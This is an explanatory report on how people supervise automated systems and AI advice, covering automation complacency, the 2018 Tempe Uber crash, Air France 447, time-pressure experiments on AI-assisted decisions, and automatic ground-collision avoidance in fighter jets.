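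In this example, the first improvement to the machine makes the human-machine pair five times worse, and a hundredfold improvement leaves it performing about as well as it did at the start. With other numbers, every improvement would help. But engineers can't assume a person will keep catching 99% of failures once failures are rare.

People also have trouble knowing *p*. A driver whose car has handled 1,000 trips without a mistake can only rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about 1 in 330 trips. That rate is far too high for a failure that could kill someone, but the car will feel perfectly reliable. The driver also makes all the effort of staying alert, while a pedestrian may suffer much of the harm if the driver doesn't. Checking less can therefore be reasonable from the driver's point of view and still be complacent given the real risk.

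### Do failures get worse as automation increases?

*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined data from 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. These declines were most likely once automation went from analysing information to selecting actions.

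In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear control room and did not find the predicted trade-off. They argued that results from simplified laboratory tasks may not carry over to such settings, where trained crews can rely on procedures, alarms and each other.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the effect. Their objection is reasonable, because a null result from a small number of professional crews can't exclude a moderate effect. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that students who learned a task that morning are a poor model of a licensed crew. It is therefore reasonable to assume the trade-off by default when one briefly trained person supervises a machine alone, as in a car, but it is much less certain for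 an expert team. The 1999 experiment by Endsley and Kaber is another reason not to treat the boundary at action selection as a fixed rule.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h). The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cabin video. This timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

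| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her |
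| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency and starts a one-second pause before any braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, and the car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. It relied on the operator to act during the pause, but the car did not signal to the operator that the pause had begun, and the first alert came far too late for anyone to act on.

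The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start an effective response. In experiments, drivers need a little under three seconds on average to take over, so paying attention would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but would not have guaranteed that the car stopped in time.

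The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her phone use was also ordinary rule-breaking, since Uber banned phones, and one crash can't show how much the car's reliability contributed. But Uber had made inattention easier and more dangerous by having supervisors who rarely looked at the cabin video and by starting to test with one operator per car instead of two about five months before the crash.

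Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results in a track test, where a standard car either missed the dummy or hit it much more slowly. In the simulations, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, when a driver who had just looked up could have done little. After the crash, Uber left Volvo's braking on and put a second operator back in the car.

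### Air France 447, 2009

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. According to BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain was resting, but the two copilots had been discussing the weather and noticed at once that the autopilot had disconnected, so inattention does not explain the crash.

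The pilot flying took the controls at 2:10:05 and raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The other copilot saw that they were climbing and told him to descend, but the pilot flying made only small corrections, which were not enough. After 46 seconds a continuous stall warning began, which meant the wings were about to lose lift and the nose had to come down. The warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not identify the stall either. The recordings end at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

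The displayed speeds had been wrong for about a minute at most. But below 60 knots the aircraft's computers rejected the readings that triggered the stall warning, so the warning stopped when the aircraft was flying most slowly, even though the pilot's error continued. When the pilot finally made the right correction and lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

The BEA found that neither copilot had received high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. It also doubted that airline training in general built and maintained the ability to recognise a stall. The accident is weak evidence for Bainbridge's argument that disuse erodes skill, because a pilot can't lose a skill he never acquired. It is stronger evidence for her point about takeover, because the autopilot returned control when the instruments were least reliable,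 and the crew never correctly understood what the aircraft was doing.

### Supervised driving and driver-monitoring cameras

Drivers of level 2 cars have a similar job to the Tempe operator, usually without any training in how to supervise a machine. US regulators keep finding crashes in which that supervision failed or may have failed. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. In January 2025, it stepped up an investigation of Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system after two fatal night-time crashes into stationary vehicles. NHTSA noted that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects when the car was travelling at 62 mph or more, to limit false detections. Uber had made a similar trade-off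 in Tempe, and both designs depended on the driver watching the road.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights, by cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised). An open investigation is not a finding of a defect, and these counts don't measure how often supervision fails, because nobody reports the times a driver corrects the car. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, said they had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. That year the Insurance Institute also rated the safeguards of 14 such systems, including how well they monitored the driver, and found 11 of them poor.

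Carmakers increasingly use a cabin camera to keep drivers watching the road. Since July 2026, European Union rules have required all new cars to have a distraction warning that alerts a driver who looks away for about 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. The Tempe operator looked down six seconds before impact, so such a warning would have sounded with about 2.5 seconds left. That might have been enough, and it would have been much better than an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The warning would also have gone off repeatedly earlier in the drive, which might have mattered more. After the crash, Uber installed a similar system that alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor.

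These cameras mostly measure where the eyes and head are pointing. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) tested whether looking at the road is enough to prevent a crash. In the study, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track until it failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 still crashed while looking at the obstacle.

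A camera can therefore correct the direction of a driver's gaze, which prevents some crashes because nobody can respond to a hazard they haven't seen. But Victor's drivers had seen the hazard. They didn't understand that the car wouldn't deal with it, and half an hour of faultless driving had led them to expect that it would. Monitoring their gaze could not have corrected that expectation.

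## How does time pressure change the use of AI advice?

Time pressure can change how people use a machine's advice from the first decision, whereas complacency develops gradually as they watch the machine work without failing. Hurried people often rely more on AI advice, but that is not necessarily a mistake, because they have good reasons to defer as well as bad ones.

### Two reasons to defer in a hurry

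*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI advice acts as an anchor, a first piece of information that pulls later judgements towards it, even when it is arbitrary. A person starts from the machine's answer and adjusts it while taking in the evidence. Adjusting takes effort and time, so a hurried person stops sooner and ends up closer to the machine's answer.

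Deferring to the machine may also be the best use of scarce time. Under a deadline, checking its advice on one case leaves less time for the next. People's own judgement also gets worse when they rush, so a decent adviser becomes more useful by comparison.

Both accounts predict that people under time pressure will accept more wrong advice. If advice acts as an anchor, it should influence people even when they have reason to distrust it, and the extra errors should bring no benefit. If people follow advice to save time, they should follow a good adviser more than a poor one, and the extra errors should come with a gain in speed or overall accuracy.

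The accounts also differ about cases where people answer before seeing the advice. In the anchoring account, their own answer is then the anchor, so time pressure should make them stick to it and reject good and bad advice alike. The time-saving account does not predict this, because an accurate adviser is still worth following even when its advice comes second.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments in which people with less time stayed closer to whatever came first, which fits the anchoring account. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task, and people with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's advice after people had given a first answer, and people with more time were more likely to switch to the advice.

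### Sick aliens and a 60-second clock

Swaroop and colleagues asked online participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each alien came with symptoms and a set of rules. In one puzzle, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquillisers. The best medicine scored one point, a workable but inferior one half a point, and a wrong one nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and an inferior or wrong one 20% of the time each, so its average score was 0.70. It also named the intermediate symptom behind its choice, which made the advice fairly easy to check.

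Some participants got no AI advice, some saw the advice together with the puzzle, and some had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. A fourth group got a random mix of the three. Under time pressure, participants had 60 seconds on a countdown clock for each puzzle, and those who answered before seeing the advice had another 20 seconds to reconsider. Participants could go over the limit, but the clock then turned red and showed negative numbers.

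In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without time pressure. Those who saw the advice first matched flawed recommendations 56% of the time under pressure and 51% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked under pressure kept hurrying after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute block, either with or without time pressure.

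The table shows averages from the second experiment. Overreliance is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that matched the participant's final answer.

| | Score: no clock / clock | Seconds per puzzle: no clock / clock | Overreliance: no clock / clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

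Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first followed flawed recommendations far more often, but their average score barely fell and they worked almost twice as fast. People without advice also sped up, but their scores dropped sharply. Time pressure therefore made people more likely to be misled by the advice, but it also made the advice more valuable. Average score divided by average time was about 1.1 points a minute for hurried participants when the advice came first, 0.8 when it came second and 0.7 when there was none. Without time pressure, it made almost no difference whether the advice came first or second.

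This is roughly what the time-saving account predicts, but the scoring was lenient. Agreement with flawed advice rose by 18 percentage points, which affected about 7% of all puzzles because only 40% had flawed advice. Half of the flawed recommendations still earned half a point. The same behaviour would look much worse if a wrong medicine killed the patient.

The evidence for anchoring is mixed. Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the advice matched fewer flawed recommendations than those who saw the advice first, which suggests that answering first protected them somewhat. But if they were anchoring on their own answers, time pressure should have made them resist the advice more, and it did not. If anything, their overreliance rose slightly. Some of the measured overreliance may not be reliance, because the measure also counts people who reached the same inferior answer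 on their own.

Swaroop and colleagues split the participants who got AI advice into two halves by how often they matched its flawed recommendations. The less reliant half scored higher than both the AI alone and the unaided group, with and without time pressure. Under time pressure, the more reliant half scored higher than the unaided group but not clearly higher than the AI alone.

This split is partly circular because rejecting bad advice raises a person's score, but most of the pattern remained when the researchers sorted people by their reliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the next ten. The less reliant people may also have been better at the puzzles, and if so, they should be compared with the better half of the unaided group. The experiment therefore suggests that some people can improve on an AI's answers under time pressure, but it does not show that their resistance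 to advice is the reason.

The timing of advice mattered most for the half of participants who relied on it more. In the group that got a random mix, these people scored 55% on hard puzzles under time pressure when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. The less reliant half did about equally well either way and finished sooner when the advice came first.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

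In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a task from their own work. Most had more than 15 years' experience. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's figure on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The researchers counted a case as automation bias if someone who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong advice. An answer was right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one form of DNA sequencing. Automation bias occurred in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%. In another 29, good advice led the person to correct a wrong answer.

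Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, with 19 cases in 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. But it may have made the errors larger. In those cases, the assisted answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. That is plausible, but the errors varied widely and there were only 19 cases in each condition, so the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

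The AI also may not have caused all 38 cases. People who estimate the same image twice don't always give the same answer, and no group repeated the task without help. With the AI, average errors fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, although practice may explain part of the drop because the assisted round always came second.

There is clearer evidence of deference in how far people moved towards the advice. If *I* is a person's first estimate, *A* is the AI's estimate and *F* is the person's final one, the weight on the advice is

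w = (F − I) / (A − I).

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that stays between 0 and 1 and found that the average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

This looks like anchoring, but someone who combined the two estimates perfectly might have done the same. If the errors of the human and the AI are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate average puts a weight on the advice of

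w* = h² / (h² + a²),

where *h* is the typical size of the human's error and *a* is the typical size of the AI's. Suppose the AI is as accurate as an unhurried pathologist, with a typical error of 13.6 points. The best weight is then 0.50 without a countdown. With one, the pathologist's own error rises to 15.3 points, and the best weight rises to about 0.56. Under that assumption, the pathologists responded to haste about as much as they should have.

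Participants also gave some weight to advice that was worse than their own estimate, though less than they gave to better advice. This pattern fits anchoring, but a sensible person who can't reliably tell good estimates from bad ones would do the same.

### When the advice comes second

People in a hurry may settle on an answer before advice reaches them. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 trauma-trained clinicians 12 recorded cases of injured children, each with a spoken report and a countdown. Some cases included recommendations about whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. These recommendations appeared at the end of the report, with 30 seconds left, and were right 75% of the time.

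In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. Clinicians who saw a correct recommendation seldom changed their minds. When their first answer was wrong, they switched to the right one 15 times and kept their own 51 times. Incorrect recommendations did little harm, since clinicians switched to a wrong answer only twice after seeing one.

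The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high for clinicians who had the AI's display and recommendations as for those without AI. But Mastrianni and colleagues detected no difference in accuracy between cases where the recommendation was correct and cases where it was incorrect, so following the recommendations probably explains little of the improvement.

Algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results, can be as dangerous as automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress.

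Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters told participants either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that it was still being tested, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

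The main results come from the five easier trials, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. After AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to and knowledge of AI, and accuracy in practice rounds.

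The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. Wrong advice must therefore have contradicted the cadets' first answers more often, which makes their low rate of switching more impressive. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public.

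Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but the comparison can't establish that. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. West Point also selects its students. Everyone worked under a time limit, so the experiment does not show how much haste contributed to their errors.

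Kahn and colleagues recorded cadets as rejecting correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials against 45.1%. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. The researchers say they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the 516 cadet trials they analysed almost exactly match the total number of easier trials with AI advice. If the analysis included all of those trials, the figures count people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

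### Do people and AI do better together?

A person with AI advice can do better than the same person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. The usual benchmark for both comparisons is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, human-AI combinations scored 0.64 higher than humans alone but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the human or the AI.

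*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, summarises evidence that human-AI combinations had performance losses on decisions and gains on creating content. They tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the human, and better than either alone when the human outperformed the AI. Experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI. AI agents searched the literature, chose 420 papers and extracted 1,955 results. Humans and AI together again did better than humans alone, by 0.53, but again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second estimate uses only 171 results because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so errors by the AI agents could have affected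 the estimates.

These averages do not isolate hurried decisions, but they suggest that time pressure could make human-machine combinations perform worse than the machine alone. If haste impairs the person more than the machine, the machine will more often be the better of the two, and combinations have tended to fall short in such cases. That did not happen with the alien puzzles, where hurried people with advice averaged 0.74 to 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the AI. The AI was far from perfect and its reasoning was easy to check, so people could correct some of its mistakes.

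Some researchers think the benchmark is too pessimistic because most participants never had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 figures. Only ten included conditions in which people learned whether their decisions were right. Human–AI combinations did slightly better than the better partner alone in those conditions (0.12) and slightly worse in the others (−0.17), though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice.

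None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result. The result is still a good reason not to assume that people in a half-hour session with an unfamiliar AI perform as well as trained people could. Feedback helps most when it is prompt and accurate. A simulator can provide that, but an operator in a real emergency may learn late or never whether rejecting the machine's advice was right.

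### From puzzles to real danger

The people in these experiments had little at stake. Participants who solved the alien puzzles earned about $11 an hour, and the cadets took a 12-minute survey for very little course credit. The trauma clinicians had the right training, but they worked alone from recordings, with no patient present. The pathologists faced a countdown on each image, whereas in a pathology laboratory the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting.

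Real danger could either increase or decrease people's reliance on AI advice. Experienced pathologists give less weight to the AI's estimates, which makes them less likely to be misled by bad advice but also less likely to benefit from good advice. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports an experiment in which people took longer over AI-supported diagnoses when more was at stake. At low stakes, those who took longer were better at sticking to a correct answer when given bad advice, but this advantage largely disappeared at high stakes. An emergency raises the stakes and also removes the extra time. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier experiments conflict, with some finding more reliance on automation under time pressure and others less.

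Trained operators also know things that are not on the screen. An emergency doctor can notice that a patient looks worse than the data indicate, while the puzzle-solvers had everything they needed in front of them. But operators often have several jobs at once, and people watching automated gauges missed far more faults when they also had to fly a simulated aircraft. The puzzle-solvers could give each decision their full attention and had at least seven seconds to make it, whereas a driver may have only two or three seconds to brake.

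The percentages therefore should not be used as error rates for a cockpit or a command post, or compared with one another. The 59% in the alien experiment is a share of flawed recommendations, many of them workable, while the pathologists' 7% is a share of all assisted estimates. It is safer to assume that haste will weaken unaided judgement and that the order of advice will matter. An organisation that wants to know how often its own operators accept bad advice would have to plant errors in the system they use and test the operators at their usual working speed.

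## What kinds of AI support help in seconds?

The cadets who identified aircraft with an AI's help had at least seven seconds, enough time to read a recommendation and reject it. A pilot diving towards the ground may have less than four. People can make less of the decision when they have less time, so the table orders kinds of support by how much of the decision each leaves to the person.

| Support | What it leaves to the person | Time the person needs | Typical failure |
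|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting information | Understanding, choosing and acting | Enough for the whole decision | It omits or misstates something important |
| Warning | Working out a response and carrying it out | Several seconds, plus the manoeuvre | False alarms teach people to ignore it |
| Recommending an action | Judging the advice and carrying it out | About 5 seconds if rehearsed, more to check the advice | People follow bad advice or reject good advice |
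| Sharing the controls | Steering, with freedom to resist | Little while the machine is right, enough to overpower it when it is wrong | It pushes the wrong way or suddenly stops helping |
| Acting as a last resort | Setting limits beforehand and resuming control afterwards | None at the time | It acts when it shouldn't, or fails to act |

These times are rough, but *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, collects some benchmarks from aviation. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The instruction comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and US guidance assumes that a pilot takes five seconds to respond.

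US Air Force testers grade a planned dive by the time available for the pilot to notice a mistake and start recovering. More than 8 seconds is routine, less than 4 is medium risk, and less than 2.5 is high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a well-tested automatic recovery system. These limits are for alert test pilots who know what is coming, and most other pilots would need longer. Nobody has statistically validated the crash probabilities attached to the limits.

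### Faster information for aircrews

In May 2026, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee about an AI tool that his command had used since the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. The tool takes Top Secret intelligence about threats, converts it to a lower classification and sends it to cockpits and drone control stations. He said this takes two to three seconds, compared with 20 to 30 minutes when people did it by hand (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

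The tool shortens the wait before a decision and leaves the decision to the crew. A crew that learns of a missile battery 20 minutes earlier may have time to plan a route around it. But if the software gives the wrong location for the battery, the crew may have no way to tell. Conley said that humans were now "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time", so a person may not catch the error before the crew acts on it.

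Conley also said his command had data indicating the tool had saved many aircraft in 60 days. The remarks Seck quotes include no number or comparison with crews who lacked the tool. To count the saves, analysts would have to estimate which aircraft, without the tool, would have flown within range of a threat and been hit.

There is even less evidence for AI target identification. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) describes software, tested on Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter, that helps pilots tell friend from foe at distances where they must rely on sensors. The company said the software could enable "faster and superior operational decisions". Semafor also cites a 2025 report warning that military AI can hallucinate and that it lacks good training data because unfriendly countries hide what their aircraft can do. A successful test against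 familiar aircraft would therefore show little about how the software handles unfamiliar ones.

Also in February 2026, AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relayed a report that US test pilots had used AI aboard an experimental jet to evade a simulated missile. Neither account gives an error rate or compares pilots with and without the AI. The public claims of success for all three systems come from the organisations that built or used them.

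### Sharing the steering wheel

In haptic shared control, a person and a machine steer at the same time through the same wheel or stick. A motor pushes the wheel towards the path that the machine would take, and the driver can yield to the push or resist it. In its simplest form, the motor's torque is

T = K (θₘ − θ),

where *θ* is the current angle of the wheel, *θₘ* is the angle the machine would choose and *K* sets the strength of the guidance. With a low *K* the driver feels a hint, and with a high *K* the wheel nearly steers itself. The driver can feel continuously what the machine is trying to do. Because the driver's hands are already on the wheel, a disagreement does not require a takeover.

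Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015), in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, compared four versions of steering support with 32 people in a driving simulator. Two versions stayed passive until the car was half a metre from the centre of the lane. The other two guided the driver continuously, one twice as strongly as the other. All four prevented errors of more than 0.7 metres, and continuous guidance kept the car closest to the centre. Near the end of each drive, the experimenters switched the support off without warning. After continuous guidance, drivers steered worse for a short time, but this did not happen after the other two versions.

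A machine that stops helping is also easier to deal with than one that steers the wrong way. A driver whose wheel pulls towards a stationary lorry has to notice the pull, realise it is wrong and overpower it. Raising *K* improves lane-keeping when the machine is right but makes the machine harder to overpower when it is wrong. Designers can limit the torque so that any driver can overpower the machine, but then it can't save a driver who is pushing the wrong way or has fallen asleep against the wheel.

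### Why fighters needed more than warnings

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. High acceleration can drain blood from the brain and make a pilot black out. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that a quarter of the US Air Force fighters destroyed over the previous 40 years were lost this way. Extra training did not prevent these crashes, and neither total nor recent flying experience predicted which pilots would crash.

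The Air Force first tried visual and audible warnings, but an unconscious pilot can't respond to them. A warning also has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounds when the pilot is diving on purpose and intends to pull out. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, say that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" these excessive warnings.

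A simplified calculation shows how much height a warning costs. If a jet at speed *V* is diving at an angle *γ* and its pilot pulls up with a constant force of *n* times gravity, the height it loses before levelling out is

Δh = (V² / g) × ln[ (n − cos γ) / (n − 1) ],

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and the speed stays constant. At 250 metres a second in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up takes about 450 metres. The jet is descending at about 177 metres a second, so a second spent rolling upright first brings the total to about 630 metres. Allowing five seconds for a pilot to respond to a warning raises it to about 1,500 metres. A pilot attacking a ground target might deliberately dive well below that height, and would then regard the warning as false.

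### How automatic ground-collision avoidance works

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) removes the pilot's reaction time from this calculation. Its first version, in the 1980s, used a radar altimeter that measured only the height directly below the aircraft and so could not detect a mountain ahead. Since 1992 it has used a stored map of terrain heights. Griffin and colleagues describe four steps that the computer repeats throughout the flight.

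1. It locates the aircraft on the map and selects the terrain ahead. The search area is usually shaped like a fan, which bends into a turn when the aircraft is turning. In a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could pull out in any direction.
2. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which reduces the landscape to a single profile.
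3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, by rolling its wings level and pulling up at 5 g.
4. It compares the predicted path with the profile. If they touch anywhere, it commands the recovery.

The third step lets the system wait. The computer does nothing as long as a recovery begun now would still clear the terrain, even if the jet is pointing straight at a hillside. It acts when the recovery path is about to run into the terrain, which is close to the last moment the manoeuvre can work.

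Before the aircraft manoeuvres, separate monitors check that the navigation and other components are working properly. During the recovery, the system can cancel the pilot's stick and pedal movements. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, early testers let the pilot override every recovery until they found that even a slight push the wrong way could take the jet below its minimum altitude. Once the jet is clear of the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot.

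### What pilots count as a nuisance

The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, avoid interfering with the mission, and prevent collisions. If preventing a collision conflicts with either of the first two requirements, the system stays inactive. Collision prevention comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and it can't prevent collisions if it annoys them into doing so.

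Earlier designers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the Auto GCAS researchers used time, according to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015). Pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up at their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the researchers identify recoveries that pilots had started earlier or later than they intended.

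The researchers used these flights to find the point after which pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery premature. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that point and the last moment at which the aircraft's hardest recovery would still clear the ground. The system has to start its recovery within this time.

The recovery also has to be forceful. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that pilots may see a gentle recovery as unnecessary because they could have flown it themselves. A gentle recovery must also begin earlier. In the example above, limiting the jet to 2 g would raise the height needed from about 630 metres to about 1,800 metres.

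Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said that the absence of false alarms mattered most to their trust in the system. The pilots also liked two arrowheads on the head-up display that move together as a recovery approaches. The researchers warn that pilots could use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground, treating a safety system as a combat tool. Because the interviews covered only test pilots, they can't show whether front-line pilots do this. The study is also not independent, since one of the researchers, Mark Skoog, had helped to test the system.

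### The record of saves

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system performed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flight tests in California. The system entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019.

Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for fighters, describes a save in which a student pilot lost consciousness and his F-16 descended rapidly. He was less than four seconds from impact when the jet rolled upright, pulled up at 5 g and levelled off. His instructor did not know whether the student or the system had recovered the jet until they watched the head-up display recording. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes what appears to be the same case and adds that the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder himself.

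By July 2020, the system had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. By December 2026, it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, quoted in NEWSru.co.il's report on Israel's plan to install the system, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

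The laboratory and Lockheed Martin developed the system together, so neither count is independent. But some of the cases are hard to dispute, since an unconscious pilot four seconds from the ground had no other way to survive. In the F-16's first decades of service, collisions with the ground destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people, according to Mayer, in *Symposium presents case study in saving lives*. A full evaluation would compare collisions per flying hour before and after installation, and would include crashes that the system failed to prevent and any that it caused. The list of saves includes none of this, but it is still much stronger evidence than the public has for the newer AI tools.

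Many F-16s still lack Auto GCAS. Taiwan lost one on a night mission in January 2026 and asked the United States to speed up installation, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. Older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so they need new wiring and a special computer to use the system. Taiwanese reports suggest that the work will last until 2028. Auto GCAS might not have saved this pilot, because it needs working electronics and he had reported a computer fault that hid his flight path and altitude. The US Navy will begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

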